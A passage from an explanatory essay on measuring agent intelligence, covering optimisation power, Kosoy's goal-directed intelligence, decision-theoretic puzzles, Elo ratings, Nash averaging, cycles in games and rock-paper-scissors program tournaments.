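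Yudkowsky acknowledged that if every shortcut is allowed, nobody can calculate an agent's optimisation power on a real problem, because nobody can list all the possible outcomes. He gave up on an operational test and treated the measure as an ideal to approximate.

Yudkowsky's rule for inferring goals from observation is that the description of the goal and of the agent's power must be shorter than the later observations it allows us to predict. The lottery that drew 6-39-45-46-48-36 one day in October 2008 fails this test, even though it would score a great many bits if we said it "wanted" those numbers, because describing that goal takes as long as describing the draw. A coin that always lands heads doesn't need a goal either, because "it always lands heads" is already a complete description.

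Yudkowsky defined intelligence as *efficient cross-domain optimisation*, so he didn't equate it with optimisation power alone. Two cases from the comments on his essay show why the qualifications matter. A village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account can bring about outcomes that Einstein can't, without having become cleverer. Conversely, if an AI's only goal is to stop a certain coin from landing heads, the goal is too easy to reveal the AI's ability. The AI can never score more than about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a vast observatory to make sure that the coin is gone.

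### Ten million bits from a few lines of code

A reader named Toby raised a harder objection. One task is to output ten million identical bits. Only two strings qualify, all 0s and all 1s, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. (Yudkowsky calls this the alternating-bits problem in his reply. The score is the same, because exactly two strings alternate.) Another task is to output ten million bits that play as a pleasant song when read as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so success is worth fewer bits. Yet the first task takes only a few lines of code, and the second is much harder.

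Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because our minds find the short program without noticeable effort. A searcher who couldn't see the pattern, and who had only a black box that returned pass or fail, would find it harder than the song. He held that a problem's difficulty depends on the way of searching, and he took random selection as the base case. Toby had in mind how impressive a solution is to humans. Yudkowsky thought that one should build that notion on optimisation power, adding a good deal of detail about how humans search.

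Another commenter answered that a black box of this kind changes the problem. If the box instead reported how close each attempt came, the repetitive string would again be much easier than the song. The discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* contains a cleaner version of the objection. Given *x* and *z*, finding the *y* for which *x* + *y* = *z* takes one subtraction, while finding true-or-false values that satisfy a complicated logical formula may take an astronomical amount of work. One can choose the two problems so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, and a pocket calculator then earns as many bits as a program that could solve some of the hardest problems in computer science.

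Difficulty does seem to depend on the searcher, but optimisation power still measures the size of the target rather than the ability needed to hit it. Legg and Hutter's weights have a similar limitation, because they are based on complexity and a complex environment can be easy.

A score based on the size of the target can also rise for no good reason. In a game from *A universal score for optimizers* (2018), an agent picks a number from 1 to 10 and receives that much utility. Picking 8 scores log₂(10/3), or 1.74 bits. If the agent plays twice and picks 8 both times, only 15 of the 100 possible pairs have a total of 16 or more, so it scores 2.74 bits. The score keeps rising with every round, although the agent only repeats the same mediocre choice.

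A commenter there proposed comparing the agent with randomly written programs instead of random actions. The program "always pick 9" has a fixed chance of being generated and beats the agent however long the game lasts, so the agent's score can't rise without limit. This also deals with Toby's example. If a 50-bit program prints ten million zeros, a random program has at least a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of doing so, so the task is worth at most 50 bits.

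### Hanson's objection and the partial ordering

An agent with enough time can get the maximum score by trying every possibility. Yudkowsky therefore suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this makes little sense and recommended a *production function*, which relates a system's output on a task to all its inputs and features. A bakery's production function gives the number of loaves for any combination of flour, ovens and bakers, so one can work out how many loaves another baker would add. For a mind, the inputs might include computing time, memory and data. Hanson admitted that it would be hard to group such different inputs and tasks, and to say which features count as intelligence.

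*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* concedes much of this. Suppose one mind gets 40 bits of optimisation from a trillion calculations, and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but 80-bit solutions are about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times rarer, so the second mind is probably better designed. But Yudkowsky doubted that economics could supply the right formula. Economists compare unlike goods by their market prices, which assumes that someone has already valued them well. Ideas are also hard to count, since two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. And if an evaluator sees a mind trade two units of processing for one of memory, the evaluator can't tell whether memory is worth twice as much or the mind is bad at using processors.

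Yudkowsky settled for a *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs of agents and leaves others unranked. One agent ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. A mind that gets 50 bits from a trillion calculations ranks above one that gets 40 from a trillion, but neither can be ranked against a mind that uses two trillion. He also ranked human engineers above natural selection, because he expected them to make far better products if they had the 3.85 billion years and perhaps 10⁴⁴ experiments that evolution has had.

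The partial ordering is a sensible fallback, but it often won't settle which of two agents is more intelligent. To compare the 40-bit mind with the 80-bit one, the evaluator would have to run each on the other's budget, and even that might not be enough. In Legg and Veness's experiments, the approximation of AIXI came first in long runs but fell behind simpler learners in short ones. When the ranking changes with the budget like this, the evaluator should report a curve of each agent's performance at every budget, which is close to what Hanson asked for.

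### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed a measure in 2020 that deals with unknown goals and with the resources needed to find a solution. She started by asking whether an observer can tell from behaviour alone that an agent is pursuing a goal. Testing whether the agent's policy is the best one for some combination of goal and beliefs doesn't settle this, because every policy passes. For any behaviour, however pointless, one can invent a goal of behaving in exactly that way, or a belief that anything else leads to disaster.

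Kosoy therefore charges for the goal and the beliefs. A policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least *g* if there are a utility function U and beliefs ζ for which every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + *g*.

The terms are as follows:

- C(π′) is the complexity of a policy that does at least as well as π. Since the condition covers all such policies, the simplest one decides the result, and an agent gains nothing from a needlessly long program.
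- C(U) is the complexity of the goal.
- ζ is a set of beliefs about which environment the agent is in, and ζ₀ is the *Solomonoff prior*, the weighting of computable environments from which AIXI starts.
- D(ζ₀‖ζ), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures in bits how far ζ is from ζ₀.
- *g* is what remains of the policy's complexity after paying for the goal and the beliefs.

Suppose the simplest policy that does as well as π takes 1,000 bits to describe, while the goal takes 100 and the beliefs take 50. Then π has a *g* of at least 850. Now take an agent that presses 1,000 keys in a meaningless order. We can still give it the goal "press exactly these keys", but that goal has to contain the whole list, so it takes about as many bits to describe as the policy, and *g* is about 0.

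If complexity meant only the length of the shortest program, a policy could hardly ever be more complex than its goal and beliefs, because "find the best policy for this goal and these beliefs" is itself a short program once the goal and beliefs are written down. Kosoy found two ways around this. One is to include computation in C by adding the memory a program needs and the logarithm of its running time, each multiplied by a weight. With the logarithm, searching through all strings of *n* bits adds about as much to C as writing *n* bits into the program. The rules of chess are short, but a program that plays perfectly would need either an immense search or an immense table, so perfect play would have a high *g*. The other way is to count only length and rely on the fact that no program can compute the Solomonoff prior. No program can then find the best policy for such beliefs either, and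 a policy with infinite *g*, which Kosoy calls *perfectly goal-directed*, must be uncomputable.

Contrived beliefs are harder to exclude. Kosoy intended the divergence to keep out dogmatic beliefs, and it is infinite if ζ completely rules out something that ζ₀ allows. But the dogmatic prior in the previous section keeps 1% of its probability on the usual mixture of environments, so its divergence is at most log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, however complicated the favoured policy. If the key-presser is 99% sure that one wrong key will end all reward for ever, and it cares enough about the future, only policies that press the same 1,000 keys do as well, and they all take about 1,000 bits to describe. The goal of collecting reward takes few bits, so a meaningless sequence gets a high *g*. The formula as written therefore seems to have a loophole. Reversing the divergence, to D(ζ‖ζ₀), looks like the natural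 repair, because ζ₀ gives a complicated punishing environment very little weight and the penalty should rise accordingly.

Kosoy's measure depends much less on the reference machine than Legg and Hutter's does. The invariance theorem limits how much switching machines can change the length of any program, and *g* only adds and subtracts such lengths. The switch can multiply an environment's weight in ζ₀ by a huge factor, but the reversed divergence takes the logarithm of that factor, which limits the effect on *g* to a fixed number of bits. The 100-bit translator from the previous section changes *g* by a few hundred bits at most, so it could reverse the order of two agents with a *g* of 150 and 100, but not of two agents with 10,000 and 2,000.

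Kosoy also conjectures that high *g* is rare, in the sense that a random process is unlikely to produce a policy whose *g* is much greater than the complexity of the process. That would fit the intuition that intelligence doesn't arise by accident, but it can hold only if the loophole is closed. Another of her conjectures is that a policy with a high enough *g* has a nearly unambiguous goal, so that any two goals that explain its behaviour well would recommend similar actions. She later wrote that her formal version of this was probably false, though another version might work. It is also still unknown how much computation an evaluator would need to find the *g* of a given policy.

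### Relative to a fixed class

Kosoy noted that with the goal and the beliefs fixed, *g* is essentially optimisation power. The "outcome" is the policy, and a policy of complexity C is drawn at random with probability 2⁻ᶜ. Both measures therefore compare the agent with random choice. *A universal score for optimizers* describes its version of optimisation power as the result of a contest against a bot that picks actions at random. The bot would match or beat an agent that scores 10 bits about once in a thousand attempts.

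So these measures are also relative, but to a fixed class of possible outcomes or policies. The random bot never improves. An agent's score can't fall just because its rivals improve, whereas an IQ or a tournament ranking can.

The evaluator still has to choose the class, and the score depends on that choice. If one of ten possible actions is a success, taking it scores 3.3 bits. If the evaluator splits the nine failures into 99 slight variations, taking the same action scores 6.6 bits. Kosoy's weights reduce this problem, because relabelling actions changes a program's length only by the length of the relabelling.

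Choosing the default probabilities is also difficult. Yudkowsky described being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the turns, but he can predict the destination. Measuring the friend's optimisation power means comparing the arrival with what random turns would have achieved. Abram Demski, another researcher on the theory of agents, pointed out that the probabilities given by random turns aren't the passenger's real beliefs (quoted in a comment on *Optimisation Measures*). The passenger expects to arrive whichever way the car turns, because he knows that the driver is trying to get there. To construct the default, he has to set aside what he knows about the driver and keep everything else, so he must already have identified the agent he wants to measure.

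### When the payoff depends on how the agent decides

All these measures require us to know what an agent's choice achieves, which becomes unclear when the environment contains a good predictor of the agent. In *Newcomb's problem*, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Agents who take one box average $990,000, and agents who take both average $11,000.

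Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already in them. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one, because taking one is good evidence that the box is full. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a third rule, that the agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm everywhere the algorithm matters, including in the predictor's forecast. This rule also recommends taking one box.

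In 2013, Kosoy showed that such disagreements carry over to measures of intelligence. She treated an agent's program as somebody's decision, such as an engineer's choice of code for a robot. An evidential measure is the utility we would expect on learning that the robot runs a certain program. A causal measure is the utility we would expect if someone intervened to install the program, without changing anything that had happened before. If a predictor filled the boxes before the intervention, a program that takes both boxes scores higher on the causal measure and a program that takes one scores higher on the evidential measure, so the most intelligent possible agent is different under each.

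Neither measure is entirely satisfactory. The causal measure gives its highest score to agents that predictably end up poor. The evidential measure can reward a program for good outcomes it didn't cause. For example, if robots that blink twice happened to be common only in rich worlds, blinking twice would raise a robot's score. Kosoy proposed another criterion based on *updateless decision theory*, a predecessor of functional decision theory, but it only identifies the best agents and doesn't score the others.

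Predictors can also make an agent's results depend on actions it never takes. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) extended Legg and Hutter's sum to environments that can simulate the agent. In one of them, a button appears on a quarter of the turns, and the agent earns 1 point for pushing it and loses 1 for not pushing it. On the other turns, the environment simulates what the agent would do if there were a button, then subtracts a point if the agent would push it and adds a point if it wouldn't. Always pushing averages −0.5 a turn and never pushing averages +0.5, even though each actual push earns a point. Four standard learning algorithms averaged between −0.24 and −0.50 over 100,000 steps, whereas an agent that decided by tossing a coin would have averaged 0.

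Alexander and colleagues also proved that two agents can act identically in every ordinary environment and still get different scores on the extended measure. This is possible because the extended measure includes environments that can depend on what each agent would do after an action that neither would ever take. An evaluator who only watches an agent play, in a tournament or on a benchmark, cannot detect this difference.

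### The dispute over fair problems

Defenders of causal decision theory reply that Newcomb's predictor just rewards irrational people. An environment can be rigged to favour one decision theory. For example, a mind reader could pay $1,000,000 to everyone who follows evidential decision theory and nothing to anyone else. No decision theory does best in every such environment, so *Functional Decision Theory* proposes comparing theories only on *fair* problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. In *Fair problem class*, Yudkowsky (2017) counts it as fair to pay $10 to any agent that chooses X, but unfair to pay only agents that choose X because it comes first in the alphabet. By this standard Newcomb's problem is fair, because the payout doesn't depend on why an agent takes one box. The button environment is also fair,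 because its outcome depends only on the agent's policy.

This idea is hard to turn into an exact rule. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the action, yet the original agent always loses, while other agents may not. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this case themselves and say they have no principled way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

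The dispute is sharpest in *Agent Simulates Predictor*, a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out what it predicted. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* opens by suggesting that the problem is unfair, because the predictor can foresee only algorithms below a certain complexity, so the payoff depends on how the agent decides. One reply points out that if the two met many times, the predictor could learn the agent's habits from its record, and then only the agent's policy would matter. Another contributor had defined three roughly equivalent formal classes of fair problems and found that this problem fits none of them, but he hadn't been able to define such a class for ordinary computer programs.

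The same discussion includes a game in which being cleverer is a handicap. A human and a program that can perfectly simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The human reasons that the program will predict any choice and adapt to it, and so writes 9. The program's best response is to write 1. It loses by 9 to 1 and also earns less than the $5 it would have received from an even split.

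The contributor who described this game thought that a problem is fair if it captures something about real situations, and bargaining often has this structure. The questioner replied that life can be unfair, and that a definition should pick out problems on which a single algorithm could always do well. The second notion is useful for proving theorems about decision theories, but the first seems closer to what an evaluator of intelligence needs. Problems rigged to reward a particular way of thinking are rare enough to ignore, but people and programs regularly adapt to what they know about how others decide. A measure that excluded such cases would leave out much of negotiation and competition.

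## Ratings computed from head-to-head results

Ratings are popular partly because anyone can calculate them from a list of who played whom and who won, whereas universal intelligence is impossible to calculate and goal-directed intelligence is not much easier to work with. The best-known rating system is Elo, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. Researchers now also use it to rank language models, sometimes with human votes in place of game results.

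### From odds to ratings

Elo's system makes an assumption about odds. Suppose A wins three games against B for every one it loses, so the odds of A beating B are 3 to 1, and suppose B beats C at 2 to 1. The system assumes that these odds multiply, so that A beats C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. If this holds for every three players, each player *i* can have a single positive number *s*ᵢ, its strength, such that

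P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*. In the example, A, B and C have strengths of 6, 2 and 1. An *Elo rating* is the same number on a logarithmic scale, *r*ᵢ = 400 log₁₀ *s*ᵢ, and the formula becomes

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ)/400)).

A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so the stronger player should win 91% of the time. A gap of 200 points means odds of about 3.16 to 1, or a 76% chance of winning. If games can be drawn, a draw counts as half a win and the formula predicts the average score.

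Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating changes none of the predictions. We therefore can't judge a player from a rating of 1,500 without knowing who else is in the pool. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) notes that an Elo rating is valid only within its own pool, and that the international and American chess federations use different rules for starting and updating ratings. As with IQ, if everyone in a pool improved equally, their ratings would stay the same.

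The usual way to fit ratings is to adjust them after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − predicted score),

where K is often 16 or 32. Suppose a player rated 1,600 meets one rated 1,400, and K is 32. The formula predicts a score of 0.76 for the stronger player, who gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. Balduzzi and colleagues show that this rule is a form of gradient descent, which means that each adjustment is a small step in the direction that most reduces the error of the prediction.

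One can also fit all the ratings to the whole record at once. The best-fitting ratings make every player's predicted total score equal their actual total. If A has won 15 of 20 games against B, and neither has played anyone else, the fitted gap is 191 points. If A had won all 20, no finite gap would fit, because the predicted score never reaches 100%.

A new player can get a rating by playing opponents whose ratings are already known. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, rated chess-playing language models by having each play 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, at each of six strength levels. They used Glicko-2, a refinement of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

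### A tournament as a measure of utility

Suppose a player's utility is 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss. In a round robin, where everyone plays everyone else equally often, a player with *n* opponents has an expected average score of

(1/*n*) × (expected score against opponent 1 + … + expected score against opponent *n*).

The round-robin average is Hernández-Orallo's formula for average performance from the first section, with opponents as the problems, all weighted equally. It is therefore the player's expected utility over environments drawn at random from the pool. It has the same form as universal intelligence, except that the environments are the opponents who entered, and a type of opponent gets more weight when it is more numerous rather than when it is simpler.

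Elo ratings fitted to a full round robin always rank the players in the same order as their average scores. The fit makes each player's predicted total equal their actual total, and a higher-rated player has a higher predicted total because they are predicted to score better against every opponent. Ratings are more useful when players have faced different opponents. A player who scores 50% against opponents rated 2,000 gets a rating of 2,000, while one who scores 60% against opponents rated 1,500 gets about 1,570.

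The equivalence with utility holds only if winning is all the player wants. The program in the first section that always proposed deal X earned 80 units but finished behind in all ten negotiations, so it would get the lowest possible score on head-to-head results.

Even when winning is all that matters, the player with the best average win rate may not be the one favoured against every opponent. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) describe a family of three-player examples in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. Suppose Ann beats both Bob and Cat 55% of the time, and Bob beats Cat 95% of the time. Ann is the favourite against both, but her average win rate is 55%, while Bob's is 70%. Bob therefore gets the higher Elo rating, which wrongly makes him the favourite against Ann.

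Bertrand and colleagues consider this a failure and correct it by giving each player a second number, "consistency", which is high for players who reliably beat weaker opponents and reliably lose to stronger ones. Ann would get a high strength and a low consistency. The Elo rating is wrong as a forecast of Ann's match with Bob, but it is right as a measure of expected utility over this pool. Bob does earn more here, though Ann would come first if Cat withdrew.

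### Rock, paper, scissors and a copy

Elo ratings predict results less accurately when those results form a cycle. If one player always chooses rock, another paper and a third scissors, each beats one opponent and loses to the other. All three score 1 point out of 2 and get equal ratings. The ratings therefore give each player a 50% chance of winning every match, although every result is certain.

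Now a copy of the scissors player joins the rock, paper and scissors players. Rock beats both scissors players and loses to paper, scoring 2 points out of 3. Each scissors player beats paper, loses to rock and draws with the other, scoring 1.5. Paper scores 1. Fitting Elo ratings to these results puts rock about 92 points above the scissors players and paper about 92 below them. These ratings predict that rock will beat paper 74% of the time, although paper always beats rock.

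Rock has risen to the top without improving, only because the copy raised the weight of scissors from a third of the field to half. Reversing the weights of the environments had a similar effect on universal intelligence, but a tournament's weights are much easier to change, because anyone who can enter copies can do it. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent's rating rises if someone adds many copies of an agent it beats. This can mislead training methods that use ratings to decide which agents to keep.

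Copies of an agent can also distort predictions when there is no cycle. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, the ratings mostly fit the close matches involving B and predict that A will beat C only 63% of the time.

Cycles also occur among serious programs. Balduzzi and colleagues examined results from eight Go programs, including Zen and several versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. One version of AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An extension called *multidimensional Elo*, which gives each program two extra numbers to represent its place in a cycle, predicted the right favourite in all three. However,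 people can still manipulate its ratings by adding copies of a program.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *Nash averaging* to remove the effect of copies. It uses a game in which two managers each secretly choose one of the agents to play a match. They may choose at random, with any probabilities. A manager's payoff is the natural logarithm of the odds that their agent will win. Certain wins would give infinite payoffs, so this example assumes that rock, paper and scissors each win their good match-up only 99% of the time, which gives a payoff of 4.6.

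If one manager favoured rock, the other could gain by choosing paper, and any other favourite could be countered in the same way. In the Nash equilibrium, both managers choose each agent a third of the time. An agent's *Nash average* is its average payoff against this equilibrium mixture. Rock gets 4.6 against scissors and −4.6 against paper, each a third of the time, so its Nash average is 0, and the same is true of paper and scissors.

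When a second scissors player enters, the managers have no reason to choose scissors more often. They still choose it a third of the time, and can split that third between the two copies in any way. The method splits it evenly, a sixth each. Rock's average is then 4.6/6 + 4.6/6 − 4.6/3 = 0, and the other players' averages also remain 0. A simple average over the four entrants would have given rock 1.15 and paper −1.15.

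This property, *clone invariance*, means that adding copies of an agent doesn't change anyone's score. It lets an evaluator include every available agent without first removing duplicates. But Nash averaging scores still depend on which kinds of agent are in the pool. Without paper, both managers would always choose rock, and rock would go from a three-way tie to sole first place.

One drawback of this method is that a tiny change in the results can make the scores jump. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost equal. If C wins slightly more than half its games against A, the three form a cycle and all score 0. If A wins slightly more than half, it has the advantage over both B and C, so both managers always choose A. B's score then drops to −1.5, the payoff for an 18% chance of winning, although B's own results haven't changed.

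The method can also discard most of the data. When agents attempt tasks instead of playing each other, one manager chooses the agent and the other chooses a task on which the agents will do badly. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* applied this to eight agents that had played 54 Atari video games. With raw scores, the second manager would always have chosen the skiing game, where scores fall below −10,000, so the scores first had to be put on a common scale. Four agents then tied for first place, based on only four of the games. Adding a human and a random player produced a different four-way tie, also based on four games, only one of which had counted before.

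Letting the hardest tasks count most has some merit. Balduzzi and colleagues analysed 20 entrants on Atari and found that a human tied with the best programs of 2018. They concluded that the programs had seemed superior because the collection of games suited them. But they acknowledged that "Nash is a harsh master" and that the user loses control of the weights.

Voting rules are another way to deal with copies. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* treats each task or game as a voter that ranks the agents, so scores on different tasks need no common scale. A rule called *maximal lotteries* uses a game like the one between the two managers, except that the payoff is the number of voters who prefer one agent minus the number who prefer the other. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes Nash averaging as a rediscovery of this older rule in a more general form. It says earlier extensions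 to games with more than two players, or without a fixed total payoff, did not guarantee clone invariance, and it proposes a method that does.

However, adding a copy of a player can change how some voting rules rank the others. *Copeland's rule* ranks players by how many opponents they beat head-to-head, so it would put rock first once the second scissors player is added. But in a test on 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation and conquest, it predicted players' finishing order better than Elo did.

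### How common cycles are

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In the proof, each player uses its early moves as a code to announce which strategy it is following. Both players then look up in a table who is supposed to win, and play on to produce that result. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle. The same construction works with 47 strategies even in noughts and crosses.

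Nobody would play Go this way, so the proof doesn't show how often cycles occur in practice. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore also sampled strategies from nine real games, including Connect Four and StarCraft II. For most of the games, they used search programs that looked ahead to different depths, including some designed to lose, and obtained about 1,000 agents per game.

Czarnecki and colleagues measured cycles by *Nash clustering*. The method finds the equilibrium mixture of all the agents, sets aside the agents in it as the top cluster, and repeats with the rest. An agent that beats all the others forms a cluster by itself, whereas rock, paper and scissors form a cluster of three. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at medium strength and shrank towards the top and bottom. They compare this shape to a spinning top, with skill as the vertical axis and cycles as the width. Many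 mediocre styles of play beat one another, but there are fewer ways to play very well or very badly.

Some games that theorists designed for study don't have this shape. In Blotto, where players divide troops among several battlefields, the clusters keep growing as play improves, because any predictable division loses to another.

Programs may not play like people, so Sanjaya and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more than a billion human chess games from two websites. Cycles were most common at ratings of about 1,300 to 1,700, where most of the players were, and became rarer above and below that range. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern for xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Bertrand and colleagues studied strong chess players on Lichess, one of the two websites. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, their model produced a complete ordering without cycles. StarCraft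 II results were less orderly, even for pairs with more than 200 games.

Too few games can also produce an apparent cycle. *Game Arena* (2026) found no cycles among language models in 31,472 games of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and persuasion, but samples of 1,000 of those games contained two cycles on average.

Cycles are thus a bigger problem for ratings of middling players than for those of the strongest players of games like chess. But even without cycles, a rating can depend on the pool of players, as the example of Ann, Bob and Cat shows.

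### Elo against its rivals

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, January 2026) tested how quickly different methods find the right ranking of agents. In each round, a method received two agents' scores on one task, then ranked all the agents. For Elo, the agent with the higher score counted as the winner. A ranking's error, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of the true top three agents that the method missed with the share of pairs among those three that it put in the wrong order.

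The artificial data had eight agents and 50 tasks. The researchers chose a true ranking at random, gave each task its own distorted version of that ranking, and added noise to the scores. They then repeated the test with eight copies of randomly chosen agents in the pool. The real data came from eight agents on 57 Atari games. The table shows the average error over 10,000 rounds.

| Method | Artificial data | With copies | Atari |
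|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.242 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimisation | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Copeland's rule | 0.018 | 0.040 | 0.037 |
| Maximal lotteries | 0.019 | 0.055 | 0.043 |
| Ranked pairs | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.028 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.178 | 0.241 |

Soft Condorcet Optimisation fits ratings much as Elo does, but tries to minimise the number of pairs ranked in the wrong order. Ranked pairs is a voting rule that resists distortion from added copies of a candidate. The Atari figure for Nash averaging comes from a version that adjusts its weights gradually. In the test with copies, that version had an error of only 0.019.

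Lanctot and colleagues conclude that Elo is a consistently reliable choice despite its known faults. Simple averaging did best on the artificial data, where all the tasks had the same scale, and worst on Atari, even after the researchers rescaled each game's scores from 0 to 100. Differences in scale don't affect Elo because it uses only which agent scored higher. Nash averaging did badly because it gave most weight to the tasks on which agents scored worst, where the rankings could be far from the true ranking.

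The design of the tests favoured some methods over others. Atari has no known true ranking, so the researchers used the ranking that disagreed least with those on the individual games. That ranking is the result of a voting rule and is close to what Soft Condorcet Optimisation tries to find, so the method's first place on Atari is not surprising. The artificial data always had a correct order, which put Nash averaging at a disadvantage because it is most useful when agents form a cycle and no order is correct.

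The copied agents were also chosen at random, so Elo's good result shows that it can tolerate accidental duplicates. But a developer who wanted to raise rock's rating would add copies only of scissors. Elo seems a sensible default when the organisers control which agents enter. When developers can enter as many versions as they like, a method that ignores copies is safer, even if it needs more data to find the right order.

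## Playing soundly and exploiting opponents in zero-sum games

A rating combines a player's results against everyone in the pool, so it doesn't show whether the player wins by being hard to beat or by exploiting weak opponents. A *sound* player limits how much the most dangerous possible opponent could win from it, while an *exploitative* player looks for habits in the opponents it actually meets and tries to take advantage of them. Even if winning is the only goal, the "best" player could mean either the soundest or the most exploitative.

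### A bot that plays too much rock

Suppose a bot plays rock 60% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 20%. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The table shows how five strategies do against this bot, and how much each would lose to its best counter-strategy.

| Strategy | Average score per round against the bot | Average loss per round to the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
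| Always rock | 0 | 1 |
| Always paper | 0.4 | 1 |
| Always scissors | −0.4 | 1 |
| A copy of the bot | 0 | 0.4 |

Always playing paper is the best response to the bot, because it wins 60% of rounds and loses only 20%. But it loses every round to an opponent who notices and switches to scissors. The equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random a third of the time, which no opponent can beat on average, but which only breaks even against the bot.

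The last column gives each strategy's *exploitability*, which is how much more a best-responding opponent can gain against it than against equilibrium play. In rock, paper, scissors, equilibrium play is worth 0, so a strategy's exploitability is its loss to that opponent.

A player can compromise by playing paper a quarter of the time and choosing at random otherwise. This gains an average of 0.1 per round against the bot but risks losing an average of 0.25 per round to someone who always plays scissors. Whether the risk is worthwhile depends on who the opponent is likely to be. If these are the only two possible opponents, playing paper every time gains on average only when the probability of facing the bot is above 5/7, or about 71%.

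### Rock, paper, scissors tournaments

In 1999, Darse Billings of the University of Alberta organised a tournament for programs that play this game, which is also called RoShamBo. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, and a program's only information about its opponent was the moves played so far in the match. In *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, Billings (1999) told entrants that they couldn't submit a program that played at random, and shouldn't want to, because it was "guaranteed to finish in the middle of the pack". It would average 0 against any opponent, while better programs won points from the weak ones. Similarly, in a later online contest, random programs win about half their matches and tend to rank near the middle, while the top entries win 80% to 90%, according to RPSContest's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

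Billings called random play "optimal" and play that wins the most from the actual opponents "maximal". He planned to rank the programs in two ways. One would add up each program's margins over all its matches, which favours programs that beat weak opponents by a lot. The other would repeatedly eliminate the lowest finishers, so that the winner would be a program that could beat the other strong ones, even by a little.

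Luck aside, a random player would finish in the middle of the first ranking but share first place in the second. The scores of the programs still in the tournament always add up to 0, so if the random player's score is 0, some other program must be below it, unless they are all tied. The random player therefore survives every elimination and draws the final.

The 1999 winner was Iocaine Powder, by Dan Egnor. It used several methods to predict the opponent's next move, such as counting how often the opponent had played each move and searching the match for earlier sequences like the most recent one. If a method predicted rock, the program could answer with paper. An opponent who foresaw paper would play scissors, which rock beats, and one who foresaw rock would play paper, which scissors beats. Iocaine Powder considered all three answers. It also considered three more based on predicting its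 own next move, in case the opponent was doing the same. It then used whichever combination of method and answer would have scored best so far. One of the methods was to guess at random, so the program could fall back on something close to equilibrium play when an opponent was outguessing it.

Before the tournament, some people in the online discussion expected the result to be mostly luck. Randolph Jones argued that any program that isn't random is predictable in principle, so a program that beats some opponents must be vulnerable to others. The winner would then be whichever program happened to do well against the particular entrants. Billings accepted the premise but expected the strongest programs to beat a large field of weaker ones whatever its exact composition.

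The evidence mostly supports Billings. ICGA's *Roshambo* records that Iocaine Powder also came third in the second tournament, in 2000. The winner, Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg, extended Iocaine Powder with better methods of searching the history. Every strategy in this game has a counter, but people who write programs for it seem to use similar ideas, which a good predictor can learn.

Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues tested this more directly in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (2023). They collected 43 programs from the two tournaments, including simple ones that Billings had added as targets. They trained a neural network to predict the moves of 30 of these programs, then tested it on games among the other 13. It predicted 55.7% of moves correctly, whereas random guessing would get about a third.

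Lanctot and colleagues also measured both kinds of strength. Each program played 1,000 matches against every other. The table shows each program's average winnings per match, its average loss to whichever of the 43 programs did best against it, and the difference between the two, which the researchers used as a combined score.

| Program | Average winnings | Loss to worst opponent | Combined score |
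|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
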